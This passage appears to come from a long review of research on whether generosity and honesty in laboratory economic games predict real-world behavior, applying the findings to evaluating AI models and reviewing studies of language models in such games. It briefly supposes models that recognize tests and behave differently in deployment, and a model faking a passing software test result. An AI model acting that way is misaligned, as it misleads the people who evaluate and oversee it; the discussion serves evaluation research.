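Averaging helped in two of the three games. For the prisoner's dilemma, the share of variance explained rose from about 1% to 8%. The correlation for the commons dilemma stayed weak, and its final value of 0.12 wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suggest that their students may have been too cooperative in that game for it to show differences between them, since the students left 68% of the pool untouched on average.

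The eight-round averages had reliabilities of 0.80 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.96 for the public goods game, which implies about 0.33 and 0.75 for a single round. A prisoner's dilemma round is noisier because players can only cooperate or betray, while the public goods game lets them choose an amount. Given these reliabilities, the formula predicts that averaging the rounds should raise the correlation from 0.11 to 0.17 for the prisoner's dilemma and from 0.15 to 0.17 for the public goods game, which exactly matches the observed increases.

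But the same formula limits how much noise can explain. The combined behavior score had a reliability of about 0.81. Correcting for the remaining noise in both the games and the behavior score gives a true correlation of about 0.35 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.32 for the public goods game. Even if measured perfectly, each game would leave almost nine-tenths of the differences in helpful behavior unexplained.

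These estimates could be too high or too low. The students reported their own behavior just before playing, so some may have played generously to live up to their answers, which would inflate the correlations. But the reliability figures for the games come from one session and miss day-to-day changes in mood, so the correction may be too small. Combining twelve behaviors also changes what the game predicts, since a better forecast of how helpful someone is overall may still be a poor forecast of whether she will give blood.

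Measurement error may also vary between groups of people. *Testing the Waters* (Snowberg and Yariv, 2018) compared almost all the students at a university with a representative sample of Americans and with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and found more measurement error in the non-student samples. A game could therefore correlate more weakly with real behavior among ordinary adults than among students, even if the true relationship were the same in both.

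Repeating one design many times doesn't remove errors caused by the design. List describes a project that randomly assigned thousands of people to different experiments on whether competition affects moral behavior. Results varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error.

### What this implies for AI models

Repeated runs remove most chance error from a test of an AI model. The three imaginary models misbehave in 10%, 20% and 30% of test runs. If a researcher runs each model only once, there is about a 50% chance that none misbehaves, in which case she learns nothing about their order. With a thousand runs each, she will almost certainly rank them correctly.

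Measuring models' behavior takes far more data in deployment than in the laboratory, because real failures are rarer. Suppose the best model misbehaves in 0.1% of real conversations and the worst in 0.3%. If the developer checks a thousand conversations with each, there is more than a 20% chance that the worst model will show no more failures than the best. With a million conversations each, that chance is practically zero.

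With enough data from both the test and deployment, the reliability of each measurement approaches 1, and noise can no longer explain a weak relationship between them. If the relationship is still weak across many models, the models may be recognizing the test, the scenarios may lack something important, or the grader may be making the same mistake every time.

If the defenders are right, a model's behavior in tests should get closer to its behavior in deployment as developers make the tests more like the intended use. If Camerer's finding about loss aversion applies to AI models, their behavior should differ no more between a good test and deployment than between two real uses, such as customer service and coding.

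## The view that prediction depends on matching the test to the setting

The third view is that a test predicts a behavior only to the extent that it includes the causes of that behavior. Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, compares an experiment to a globe, which is a good model of the earth's shape but a poor one of its climates. Likewise, a dictator game may show how people share a windfall with a stranger, but not how they respond when a charity collector asks for part of their wages.

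Camerer, too, expects well-matched experiments to predict well. People who hold the third view also think that an unmatched game will predict any particular behavior poorly, even if researchers measure everything precisely, and that a game matched to one setting may not help predict behavior in another.

### Sampling situations as well as people

The idea goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who in the 1940s accused other psychologists of a double standard. They studied many people to generalize about people, but they generalized about situations from one or two they had made up. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, gives the example of research on how well people judge one another's character. Psychologists would recruit up to several hundred judges and often ask them all to assess the same person. That can show how well people judge that person, but not how well they judge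 anyone else. Wolf (2005), in *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design*, quotes Brunswik's complaint that researchers typically had a "pitifully small ecological N", meaning too few situations.

Brunswik's remedy, representative design, is to draw situations from a defined population, much as a pollster draws voters. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his attempt. For four weeks an experimenter followed a student around, stopped her at random moments, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. With only one participant, Brunswik could not learn how students differ, but his 180 situations were enough to estimate how well she judged sizes in daily life.

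He proposed computing correlations across situations instead of across people, for instance between the true sizes of objects and one person's estimates of them. A developer with a single model to release could similarly check whether the kinds of request that most often lead the model to misbehave in tests also do so in real use.

Brunswik also objected that varying each feature independently, as experimenters do to separate causes, creates cases that rarely or never occur. In a study by Ebbesen and Konecni, 18 San Diego judges set bail in invented cases that combined four facts in every possible way, and three of the facts had a significant effect. When the researchers watched five of these judges set bail in 105 real cases, only one of the facts had a significant effect. This may be partly because the facts of real cases tend to be correlated, which makes their separate effects harder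 to detect. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared judgments of realistic and artificial cases. Six reported differences in how people used the information, and three reported none.

The evidence is stronger for overconfidence. Psychologists used to ask people questions such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants, and found that they were surer of their answers than they should have been. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected that the questions were unusually misleading. Atlanta has the busier airport, which is normally a sign of a bigger city, but Baltimore had more people. When the researchers asked about randomly drawn pairs of German cities, participants got 71.7% right and were 70.8% confident on average. On a hand-picked set of questions, participants got 52.9% right and were 66.7% confident. A later review of 130 sets of results found the same pattern,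 with overconfidence close to zero when researchers sampled questions representatively.

Critics objected that nobody can sample situations properly, because there is no list of them to draw from. Brunswik admitted that even his study of the student had no precisely defined population. In practice, his followers often didn't sample situations. Dhami and colleagues examined 42 of the followers' studies that used invented cases and found that 33 combined features in every possible way, as the bail study did. None of the 33 removed the unrealistic combinations.

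Other critics said they did not want to generalize beyond the experiment, which is close to Camerer's scientific view. Hammond considers this disagreement an impasse. Hogarth accepts that an abstract game is a fair test of an abstract theory, but argues that the result extends only to "abstract realities", which may have little to do with the economy.

### The same person in different situations

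People can think differently about two problems that have the same logical structure. Hogarth illustrates this with a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most choose A alone, or A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. But people have little trouble when the task is to check for underage drinking in a bar. They check the person drinking beer and the sixteen-year-old, who correspond to A and 7. Similarly, a dictator game and a real donation may prompt different thoughts even when the money at stake is identical.

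Personality psychologists found that moral and social conduct also varies with the situation. In the person–situation debate, Walter Mischel and others argued from 1968 onward that someone's behavior in one situation is usually a poor guide to her behavior in another. Seymour Epstein and others showed that personality traits predict much better when researchers average many behaviors. These findings are compatible, because a person's honesty over a whole year may be fairly stable even if her honesty at cards reveals little about how honest she is on her tax return. Wang and Navarro-Martinez took the variation between situations as a reason to expect little from games without context, and as a hint about how to improve them.

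### Four versions of the dictator game

Wang and Navarro-Martinez changed a dictator game in steps until it resembled a charity collection. They recruited 440 people, mainly current and former students of their university in Barcelona, for three experiments, and each person could join only one. On the first day, participants played one or two versions of the game, except for control groups, who did other tasks.

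A few days later everyone came back for unrelated tasks and received €15 in notes and coins that could make up almost any donation. On their way out they crossed a campus square, where a woman with a collection bucket asked them to give to a charity. She was a research assistant and recorded what each of them gave. A few weeks after that, participants got an email about volunteering from a university address unconnected to the laboratory. The researchers scored their interest from 0 to 4, mostly by which links they clicked.

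In the first experiment, participants played both the standard game, in which they could share €5 with another participant, and a version in which the gift went to a medical charity similar but not identical to the one in the square. In the second experiment, participants first earned the €5 by typing strings of characters into a computer. In the third, they earned €4.90, received it in coins, and met an assistant with a donation bucket at the laboratory door.

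| Version of the game | Average gift | Gave nothing | Correlation with donations in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | €1.38 | 25% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Charity as recipient | €2.24 | 15% | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Charity, earned money | €1.34 | 47% | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Charity, earned money, request in person | €1.21 | 40% | 0.65 | 0.03 |

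Replacing the other participant with a charity made the game look more like the square, but didn't improve the forecast. People gave away more of the money they had just been handed, including people who weren't generous later. Those who gave nothing in the square had given the charity an average of €1.96 in the game.

The correlation then rose by 0.40 when players had to earn the money. Making the request in person added another 0.07, which could easily be due to chance, but the overall improvement is much larger than chance would explain. With about 100 people per version, the margin of error puts the final correlation between about 0.5 and 0.75, and the standard game's between roughly 0 and 0.4.

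The later versions also came closer to the right *level*. In the square, between 45% and 59% of people gave nothing, depending on the group. In the game, 15% gave nothing in the version with a charity and unearned money, and 47% and 40% gave nothing in the last two versions. The study didn't test *direction*, because the researchers never made the same change, such as rewording the appeal, in both the game and the square.

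Participants also filled in questionnaires on five broad personality traits and four aspects of empathy. None of the nine scores correlated above 0.13 with donations in the square, and together they accounted for 7% of the variance. The standard game accounted for about 4%, and the final version for over 40%.

### Why noise was not the main problem

The final version and the donation in the square were each a single decision. The researchers in Belgium averaged eight rounds and combined twelve behaviors, but their best correlation was 0.28, less than half the correlation found here.

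Participants in all three experiments met the same kind of collector in the same square, so noise in the donations can't explain why the standard game did so much worse. Noise in the game itself probably doesn't explain it either. If the standard game were as closely related to real donations as the final version and only noisier, the reliability formula implies that its reliability would be at most about 0.10. Single rounds of two of the Belgian games were far more reliable than that. The standard game probably did worse mainly because it left out something that mattered in the square.

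The result also bears on Levitt and List's concern about scrutiny. Players knew they were in an experiment in all four versions, and in the last one they had to face the person asking for money. If being watched had changed the ranking of who gives more, the last version should have predicted poorly. The collector in the square was watching too, so predicting rank may depend on similar scrutiny in both places rather than low scrutiny in the test.

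### A better forecast of one behavior

None of the changes helped predict interest in volunteering. The correlations for the last two versions were practically zero, and those for the first two were too small to be statistically significant. Donations made outside the laboratory, in the square, did not predict it either. Among 366 people with complete records, the correlation was only 0.02.

The email was a crude measure of helpfulness. More than 60% of participants never clicked the link, and some of them may ignore university mail or have no free time. A better measure of volunteering might have been related to both the games and the donations. Still, the features that made the game so much better at predicting donations were specific to donations and didn't make it a better measure of kindness.

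The same may be true of AI models. A realistic simulation of a company's refund desk could predict how a model will treat customers who ask for refunds, but be useless for predicting whether it will fake a passing result on a software test. If so, a company that uses one model for both refunds and programming needs a separate test for each, and should be wary of any single score for how ethical the model is.

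### What else might explain the result

The largest jump in the correlation came between two experiments with different participants, and earning the money wasn't the only thing that changed. In the first, the researchers picked one round at random to count, so a player's gift to the charity might not have cost her anything. In the second, players made only one decision, and it always counted. Some of the increase may therefore have come from making the gift certain.

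The researchers also added the features in a fixed order, so the study shows that the features together improved the forecast, but not how much each would improve it alone. Earning the money may matter only when the recipient is a charity, for example, and a request in person might have made more difference if it had been added first.

Memory could also have inflated the correlation. Someone who has put €2 in a bucket at the laboratory door may give €2 to the next bucket out of habit, or to feel consistent. The control groups, who hadn't played any version of the game, gave about as much in the square as everyone else, so playing didn't change the overall pattern of donations, but it could still have made individuals more consistent. The final version is also so close to the real collection that it nearly measures the same act twice. The third version's correlation of about 0.58 is more impressive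 because players typed their gift into a computer with no bucket in sight.

Finally, the study was limited to one campus, one square and a group with an average age of 21. The size of the correlation might be quite different among older people, or for behavior that people try to hide, such as tax evasion.

### Naming the setting in advance

To match a game to a setting, a researcher has to decide which setting the game should represent, and economists often leave this open. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, argue that this makes claims about the games' validity hard to disprove. Defenders of a game can say it was never about the behavior it fails to predict, and can find an analogy afterwards for the behavior it does predict. Researchers have compared these games with behavior as varied as fishing for shrimp, drinking beer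 and registering library books, and with so many possible comparisons, some will show a correlation by chance.

To find out what economists expect the games to represent, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla reviewed 52 papers from leading journals, and 34 linked the games to at least one real setting. They then used a language model to review 433 papers from six other journals, and it found such links in 88%. That figure may be too high, because the model found more links than the human readers did when it repeated the first review. They also surveyed 89 people through a mailing list for experimental economists.

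They combined these sources to rank 22 kinds of setting for each game. Charity came first for the dictator game, negotiations for the ultimatum game, and the workings of groups and teams for the public goods game. For the trust game, social and household life came first and financial markets second. Nearly half of the survey suggestions for the dictator game concerned charity.

The ranking reflects economists' expectations, which can be wrong. The donations in Barcelona are an example of the setting that economists most associate with the dictator game, but the standard version of the game had a correlation of only 0.21 with them. Some of the categories are also too broad to settle whether a game matches a setting. "Social and household interactions" includes gossip, grooming before meeting someone and friends splitting a restaurant bill, so if a trust game failed to predict one of these,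 someone could still claim that it represents another.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez think games without context are useful for testing a theory that is itself abstract, and for measuring a broad tendency, in which case researchers should compare the game with many behaviors together rather than a single one. A moral testbed could also measure a broad tendency, as long as its builders name the range of behaviors it should predict.

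The third view has a similar weakness. Whenever a matched test fails, the view's supporters can say that it lacked some important feature, unless they named the important features before seeing the results. Hammond similarly demands that researchers have a theory of which features would change an experiment's result if left out. Wang and Navarro-Martinez chose three features because earlier experiments had shown that each affects giving, but adding them clearly improved the forecast at only one of the three steps. Evidently, knowing that a feature changes average giving is not enough to tell whether it will help predict who gives.

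## Do people who are generous in games act generously elsewhere?

Researchers can test the three views by measuring how the same people behave in games and in ordinary life. If the correlations stay weak even with careful measurement, that would count against the defenders of laboratory games. Strong correlations between a game and behavior that doesn't resemble it would count against the third view.

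### The London study

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez made the most systematic of these comparisons. Their 363 participants came to a laboratory at the London School of Economics (LSE) on three days of the same week. On the first day they reported how often they had done each of 20 helpful things, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second they played seven games: two versions each of the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and one public goods game.

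The seven games produced eight kinds of decision. Everyone made a dictator gift, contributed to the public fund, responded to an ultimatum offer of £5 and decided how much of a trust-game transfer to return. The other four decisions came from the ordinary ultimatum and trust games, in which half the participants moved first and half responded.

On the third day they chose between consumer products, a task unrelated to generosity. The researchers then paid each person £30, partly in small coins, and let people leave about three minutes apart. Outside, each person met a research assistant who asked for one of five things.

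| Request | People with usable data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Help carrying two bulky but light boxes | 50 | 88% helped |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% lent it |
| Donate to a children's charity | 59 | 58% gave |
| Donate to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% gave |
| Donate to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% gave |

Only one of the 40 correlations between the eight decisions and the five requests was statistically significant. Trust-game senders who passed more money also tended to give more to the children's charity, with a correlation of 0.54. The 2015 working paper lists 48 correlations because it adds a measure that pools the three donation requests, but still only this one is significant. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez suspect the result is a coincidence, since there is no obvious reason for the trust game to predict charity better than the dictator game does.

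Forty tests of unrelated measures would produce two significant results on average. According to a summary by the LSE, no correlation remains significant after a correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by 40, giving 0.125%. About 30 senders met the children's charity collector, and in a group that size a correlation of 0.54 would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time, which narrowly misses the corrected threshold. A researcher who compared eight moral testbeds with five kinds of real misbehavior across eleven AI models would also run 40 tests. Even if the testbeds predicted nothing, she should expect about two correlations of at least 0.60 in either direction.

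### What the London result can rule out

The study could easily have missed a weak relationship. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.14, the result would be significant about one time in six, and only one time in ten for decisions that half the participants made. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 400 people facing the same request, more than took part in the whole study.

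The forty weak tests are more informative together. If the true correlation were 0.14 for every pair, we would expect five or six significant results, compared with two if there were no relationship, but the study found only one. This is evidence against a correlation of 0.14 for every pair, though not decisive, because many of the decisions were made by the same people and so the results tend to be correlated. Some pairs also had little chance of showing a relationship. For example, only six people refused to carry the boxes, which left almost no variation to predict from a game.

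The pooled donations are the best single test because they cover about 180 people. Their correlation with gifts in the dictator game wasn't significant, so it must have been below about 0.15. Allowing for sampling error, the true correlation is unlikely to be above 0.3. The London data are therefore compatible with a weak link between dictator games and donations, but not with one as strong as the 0.65 that Wang and Navarro-Martinez later found for their closely matched game.

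Noise in the games probably isn't the whole explanation. Two-thirds of the correlations between game decisions were significant, and a few exceeded 0.4, so participants weren't choosing at random. But they made all these decisions in one session, for similar sums, so some of that consistency may come from the shared setting.

The questionnaire from the first day provides a larger sample, since nearly everyone filled it in. Three of the eight decisions were significantly correlated with how helpful people said they had been: the dictator gift, the amount returned from the £5 trust transfer, and the contribution to the public fund. None of these correlations was above 0.2. The sample for the London requests was too small to detect correlations of about this size, but people's reports of their own kindness are weaker evidence than watching them decide.

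The study is strong evidence that one decision in an abstract game poorly predicts one helpful act, which counts against using a dictator game to pick out generous people. It doesn't show whether scrutiny or missing context is the reason, because the games and the requests differed in both.

### The published record

The average lab–field correlation of 0.14 comes from a review of earlier research that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez added to the published version of their study. Wang and Navarro-Martinez report that 39.7% of the correlations in that review were statistically significant. Of the 26 earlier studies listed in the working paper, seven found significant correlations, five found none, and fourteen had mixed results.

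Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez think this record overstates how well the games predict behavior elsewhere. Researchers are less likely to write up a null result, and journals are less likely to publish one. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla point out that a null result is also easy to dismiss in this field. Most of the papers report one game and one behavior, and readers can't tell whether the researchers tried others.

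Selective publication could greatly inflate the average correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.14, every study has 50 participants, and journals print only significant positive results. Every published correlation would then be at least 0.28, twice the true figure.

Selective publication does not easily explain the whole record. If games predicted nothing, about 5% of correlations would be significant by chance. To raise that share to the reported 39.7%, researchers would have to publish every significant correlation and leave out more than nine-tenths of the others. They probably left out some, but omission on that scale is hard to believe when 14 of the 26 studies reported mixed results and five reported no significant correlation. The true average correlation is probably above zero and below 0.14. Results may also differ widely between studies, so the strongest positive ones deserve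 a closer look.

### Student donations in Zurich

*Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?* (Benz and Meier, 2008) studied a decision that every student at the University of Zurich made each semester. The form for renewing registration asked whether the student wanted to give 7 Swiss francs to a fund that made cheap loans to students in difficulty, and 5 francs to a fund that supported foreign students. Students filled in the form at home and didn't know that researchers would study their answers.

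At the end of ordinary classes, Benz and Meier gave 99 students 12 francs each and let them donate any part of it to the same two funds. They gave another 83 students 18 francs each and let them donate to two Swiss charities, whose names the students would learn only afterwards. They then matched each gift with the student's registration forms from the four semesters before the experiment and the four after.

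| Earlier donations on the form | Average gift to the same funds, out of 12 francs | Average gift to other charities, out of 18 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Never gave | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Sometimes gave | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| Always gave to both funds | 10.5 | 12.9 |

For the same funds, the correlation was 0.28 with earlier donations and 0.40 with later ones. For the other charities, the figures were 0.26 and 0.25. All four are well above the average in the literature, but even the highest accounts for only 16% of the differences between students.

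The results for *level* partly support Levitt and List. Students who had never given a franc on the form gave away two-thirds of their money in class when the recipients were the same funds. But there were only about eleven such students, and the form offered all or nothing for each fund, while the experiment allowed any amount in steps of half a franc.

Students gave an average of 9.46 francs in class, close to the averages on the forms of 9.07 francs before the experiment and 9.55 francs after it. The averages were close because students who never gave on the form gave more in class, which offset the smaller gifts from those who always gave the full 12 francs on the form.

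Students gave very consistently from one semester to the next, with a correlation of about 0.8, so a single form was already a reliable measure. Using one later semester instead of four reduced the variance explained from 16% to 13%, about what the reliability formula predicts. Noise in the forms can therefore explain little of why the correlation between the classroom gift and later giving is weak. The weakness could come from noise in the classroom gift, which Benz and Meier measured only once, or from real differences between giving in class and giving at home.

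Giving in the experiment with the same funds was more strongly related to later donations than giving in the experiment with unnamed charities (0.40 against 0.25), but hardly more strongly related to earlier ones. Supporters of the matching view might expect a much larger difference. With fewer than 100 students in each group, both differences could easily be due to chance. The Zurich study is better evidence for the defenders, because it found a moderate relationship in the right direction that held for two kinds of recipient and for as long as two years.

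### Fishing grounds and forests

Several studies have run games with people whose living depends on a shared resource. A fishing ground open to anyone creates a conflict much like that in a public goods game, because each fisherman gains from a larger catch but everyone suffers when the fish run out. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, studied Brazilian fishermen whose main and often only source of income was fishing. Those who were more cooperative and more patient in the laboratory exploited the fishing grounds less.

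The researchers judged this restraint from the fishermen's equipment, such as the mesh size of their nets, since a wider mesh lets young fish escape. Equipment is a good measure because it affects every catch for months, whereas a donation to a collector may depend on someone's mood that day.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Rustagi and colleagues studied 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. They used a game to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had managed their forests more successfully. These groups also spent more time patrolling for people who took wood against the rules, which helps explain their success.

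This result is about groups, so it doesn't show that the most cooperative player in a village also takes the least wood. Averaging over a group's members also removes much of the noise in individual choices. And good forest management may lead to cooperation in the game, rather than the reverse, because people who have spent years in a group with a healthy forest may have learned there that cooperation works. The game would then still be a useful sign of which forests are well managed, but a poor guide to how the same people would behave if they moved to a badly run group.

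*Cooperative behavior and common pool resources* compared individual forest users in Nepal. People who contributed more in a public goods game were more likely to have planted trees in the community forest during the previous month, and they spent more time monitoring it. These relationships held after the researchers adjusted for wealth, location and demographic factors. High contributors had also planted more trees on their own farms. They may have done so to spare the shared forest, or they may have been more hard-working or planned further ahead.

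Other researchers have compared equally similar situations and found little relationship between people's behavior in them. Benz and Meier report that Susan Laury and Laura Taylor found hardly any connection between contributions in an abstract public goods game and voluntary contributions to a real public good. Maarten Voors and colleagues, working in rural Sierra Leone, concluded that play in such experiments "has no predictive power" for behavior in naturally occurring settings. People's choices in a game may therefore be a poor guide to their real decisions, even when both involve the same conflict between private and common interest.

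One possible explanation is that the fishermen and forest users had faced the real version of the game for years, so they may have recognized it and played as they usually live. Henrich's Orma players did something similar when they likened the public goods game to their village collections. But Voors's villagers presumably had experience with shared projects too, and explanations like this are easy to come up with after seeing the results.

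Analogies between games and real behavior can be loose. Jeffrey Carpenter and Erika Seki found that Japanese fishermen who cooperated more in a public goods game were also more productive. This may be because cooperative crews work better together, but a productive fisherman isn't necessarily a generous one. A negative correlation would have been just as easy to explain, since cooperative fishermen might have limited their catch to leave more for others, as they did in Brazil.

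### Loan repayment in Peru

Karlan (2005), in *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, ran two games with the same people and got opposite answers. The participants were 864 members of FINCA, which lends to groups of poor women with small businesses in Ayacucho, Peru. Each woman has her own loan, but group members are responsible for one another's debts. Karlan looked at the loan records a year after the games.

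In Dean Karlan's trust game, both players started with three coins worth one Peruvian sol each, at a time when a poor trader earned four to eight soles a day. The administrator doubled whatever the sender passed to the receiver, who then chose how much to return. Receivers who returned more were more likely to repay their loans over the following year.

Senders who passed more coins saved less and had more trouble repaying. Economists usually interpret the sender's choice as a measure of trust, but Karlan suggests that it may reflect a taste for gambling. Senders who passed one coin got 0.89 coins back on average, and those who passed three got 2.53, so passing money lost them a little on average. A researcher who assumed that the game measures trust, as its name suggests, would have expected the senders who passed more to be good members of a lending group, and would have chosen borrowers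 who were more likely to have trouble repaying.

In the public goods game, each woman had one coin, which she could keep or hand in. If at least 80% of her group handed theirs in, everyone received two coins. Women who handed in their coin were no more likely to repay their loans than those who kept it.

The difference between the two games fits the third view well. A receiver in the trust game has someone else's money and must decide whether to give it back, as a borrower does. About three-quarters of the players also had a partner from their own lending group and could see who it was. The game therefore reproduced the relationship in which borrowers repay loans, including the chance that the other woman would be annoyed later. The public goods game involved the same group but a different decision. Contributions averaged 81%, right at the threshold, so a woman who cared only about money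 might have handed in her coin because she thought it would decide the outcome.

Two details weaken the result as support for games. Some women surely failed to repay because their business did badly, so default is only partly a sign of untrustworthiness. Also, three standard survey questions, on whether people are generally trustworthy, fair and helpful, predicted both repayment and savings, and a lender has little reason to run a game if a short questionnaire works.

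### Generosity over two weeks

These researchers all looked for a link with a particular behavior, but games might still measure how helpful someone is in general. *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?* (Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2020) gave some support to this idea. This Belgian study averaged game rounds and combined twelve behaviors, but it measured the games in one session and relied on a single questionnaire.

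A newer study, Wang and Navarro-Martinez's *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), dealt with both problems. Every day for 14 days, participants reconstructed their day and recorded the helpful things they had done. The same people played three games on seven occasions, so averaging across occasions also smoothed out day-to-day changes in mood.

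Generosity in the games correlated weakly with any single helpful act, as in London. The correlation rose substantially as the researchers combined more days and more rounds, and rose further when they corrected for measurement error. This is the best evidence for the defenders' claim that noise hides a real disposition. It doesn't contradict the London study, in which one decision mostly failed to predict one act. However, participants who like to see themselves as generous may both play generously and remember more good deeds for their diaries, a problem the London requests did not have.

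### Cheating in the laboratory and outside it

Dishonesty may be easier to predict than generosity. A player who keeps all the money in a dictator game has broken no rule, and two equally decent people may disagree about whether they owe a stranger anything. Cheating tasks leave less room for such disagreement. In a typical task, a person rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid more for a higher number.

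Researchers can spot an unlikely series of reports, even though they can't tell whether any single report is a lie. Honest reports of 42 rolls add up to 147 on average, and fewer than one honest person in 500 would reach 180. A person who reports a total of 180 has therefore almost certainly cheated, though a total of 155 may only be luck. Because the total combines many reports, it is also less noisy than one gift in a dictator game.

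Jan Potters and Jan Stoop (2016), in *Do cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field?*, gave participants a task in which they could cheat without being caught. They then paid everyone by bank transfer, deliberately overpaid some, and asked by email whether the amount was right. People whose results suggested cheating were more likely to keep quiet about the extra money. The relationship was moderate, and the two situations were similar, since in both the participant could take money from the same researchers by giving a false answer.

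In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) gave a dice task to government nurses in India. Nurses who reported suspiciously high rolls were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. This setting is further from the laboratory, but the temptation is similar, because a nurse who falsely claims to be on duty is also making an unchecked report to get money she hasn't earned.

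*Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct* (Alain Cohn and Michel André Maréchal, 2018) is a harder test for the matching view. Pupils who lied about a random outcome for cash in a laboratory task were more likely to disrupt lessons, skip homework and miss school, though none of these behaviors resembles the task. The result suggests that the task measured a broad willingness to break rules, which favors the defenders of laboratory games. But pupils who dislike school may have seen little reason to obey the rules of an experiment held there.

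These studies make a better case for laboratory tests than the research on generosity does, but they are subject to the same publication bias, and none of them compared many cheating tasks with many kinds of dishonesty, as the London study did for generosity. The cheating tasks may predict dishonesty elsewhere partly because the level of scrutiny is similar in both settings. A private die roll, an unexpected bank transfer and an unchecked attendance record all let someone cheat with little fear of discovery, whereas a dictator game usually records exactly what each player gave.

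Recent experience can distort a cheating test. *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* (Zhixin Dai, Fabio Galeotti and Marie Claire Villeval, 2018) reports that among public transport passengers in France, dishonesty in laboratory tasks was related to traveling without a ticket. But fare dodgers whom inspectors had just fined behaved more honestly in the laboratory than other fare dodgers, except when the task mentioned public transport. Testing them right after the fine with a neutral task would have underestimated their earlier dishonesty on public transport.

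## How AI models behave in games and simulated moral choices

Studies that link a person's lies in a dice task to fare dodging assume that the person has a lasting trait, such as honesty, that affects both. An AI model may not have a comparable trait. If it does, it should choose in much the same way when a researcher rewords a game, and models that are generous in one game should tend to be generous in others. Otherwise, a game result only describes how the model answers one prompt and is of little use for predicting its behavior in deployment.

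### Comparison with human players

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Raad Bin Tareaf, August 2026) compares the behavior of twelve language models with published results on people. All twelve ran on a single consumer graphics card, so they are much smaller than the leading commercial models. In the public goods game, four copies of a model each received 20 points a round for ten rounds. People usually contribute about half their points in the first round and about 15% in the last. Eight of the eleven models with complete results started within ten percentage points of the human average, but none was that close by the last round. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less.

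In the first round, but not later, most of these models contributed about as much as people did on average. Even in that round, individual contributions varied differently. Two of the eight models averaged exactly half in every run, whereas many people in the London study contributed nothing or everything.

None of the models matched people in the prisoner's dilemma, where average human cooperation is usually between 20% and 50%. Ten models cooperated in at least 73% of rounds, and the other two in 7% or less. None matched people in the dictator game either. Christoph Engel's 2011 review of dictator experiments puts the average human gift at 28% of the sum. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) found in *Benevolent Dictators?* that most of their eight models usually split the money equally. When models split it unequally, they mostly gave away more than half, although one of Alibaba's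 Qwen models was often more selfish.

A model's play can be informative even when it differs from a person's, because a company only needs to know whether behavior in the game predicts behavior in deployment. But these differences are a good reason not to assume that the correlations between lab and field behavior found in people also hold for models.

### Wording and system prompts

Einwiller and colleagues tested how much the dictator game result depends on the prompt by writing ten neutral versions of the instructions and combining them with eight system prompts, four of which came from real chatbots. Very short system prompts, such as one telling the model it is a helpful assistant, made little difference. The long prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models much more generous, including models from other companies. One of Google's Gemini models gave away far more when the money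 was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". A company that tests a model under one system prompt and deploys it under another may therefore see different behavior, even if neither prompt mentions generosity.

Dong and colleagues used their 40 rewordings of each task to measure how much the description of a game matters. For each model, they used some of the descriptions to fit a simple formula that predicted its choices from the amounts of money involved. They fitted a second formula to a description they had held back, and compared how the two formulas performed on that description. The difference runs from 0, when they perform identically, to 1. It averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries, but between 0.46 and 0.53 for the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. Wording therefore mattered most in the games that researchers use to study moral behavior. One likely reason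 is that a model can calculate which lottery pays more on average, while a fair gift depends on how it interprets the situation.

Asking models to reason before answering reduced the difference by 13% on average, but increased it by 21% in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, was among the most consistent, but Dong and colleagues tested it on only three tasks, none of which involved sharing money.

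Bin Tareaf separated prompt changes that only rearranged the same information from changes that added something, such as a selfish persona. Rearranging had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while adding content had one in 56 of 111. But some of the eight effects were very large. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, an effect that a researcher who used a single order would have missed.

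The effect of a treatment can also depend on wording. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told some models that their opponent in a repeated public goods game was a copy of themselves. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, being told this made GPT-4o contribute about 2.3 points less out of 10. The drop shrank to about 0.5 points after Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and stopped asking for reasons. In several other pairings, the effect changed sign. The result of a game can therefore fail to predict even the direction of an effect in the same game under a different prompt.

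### Differences between models

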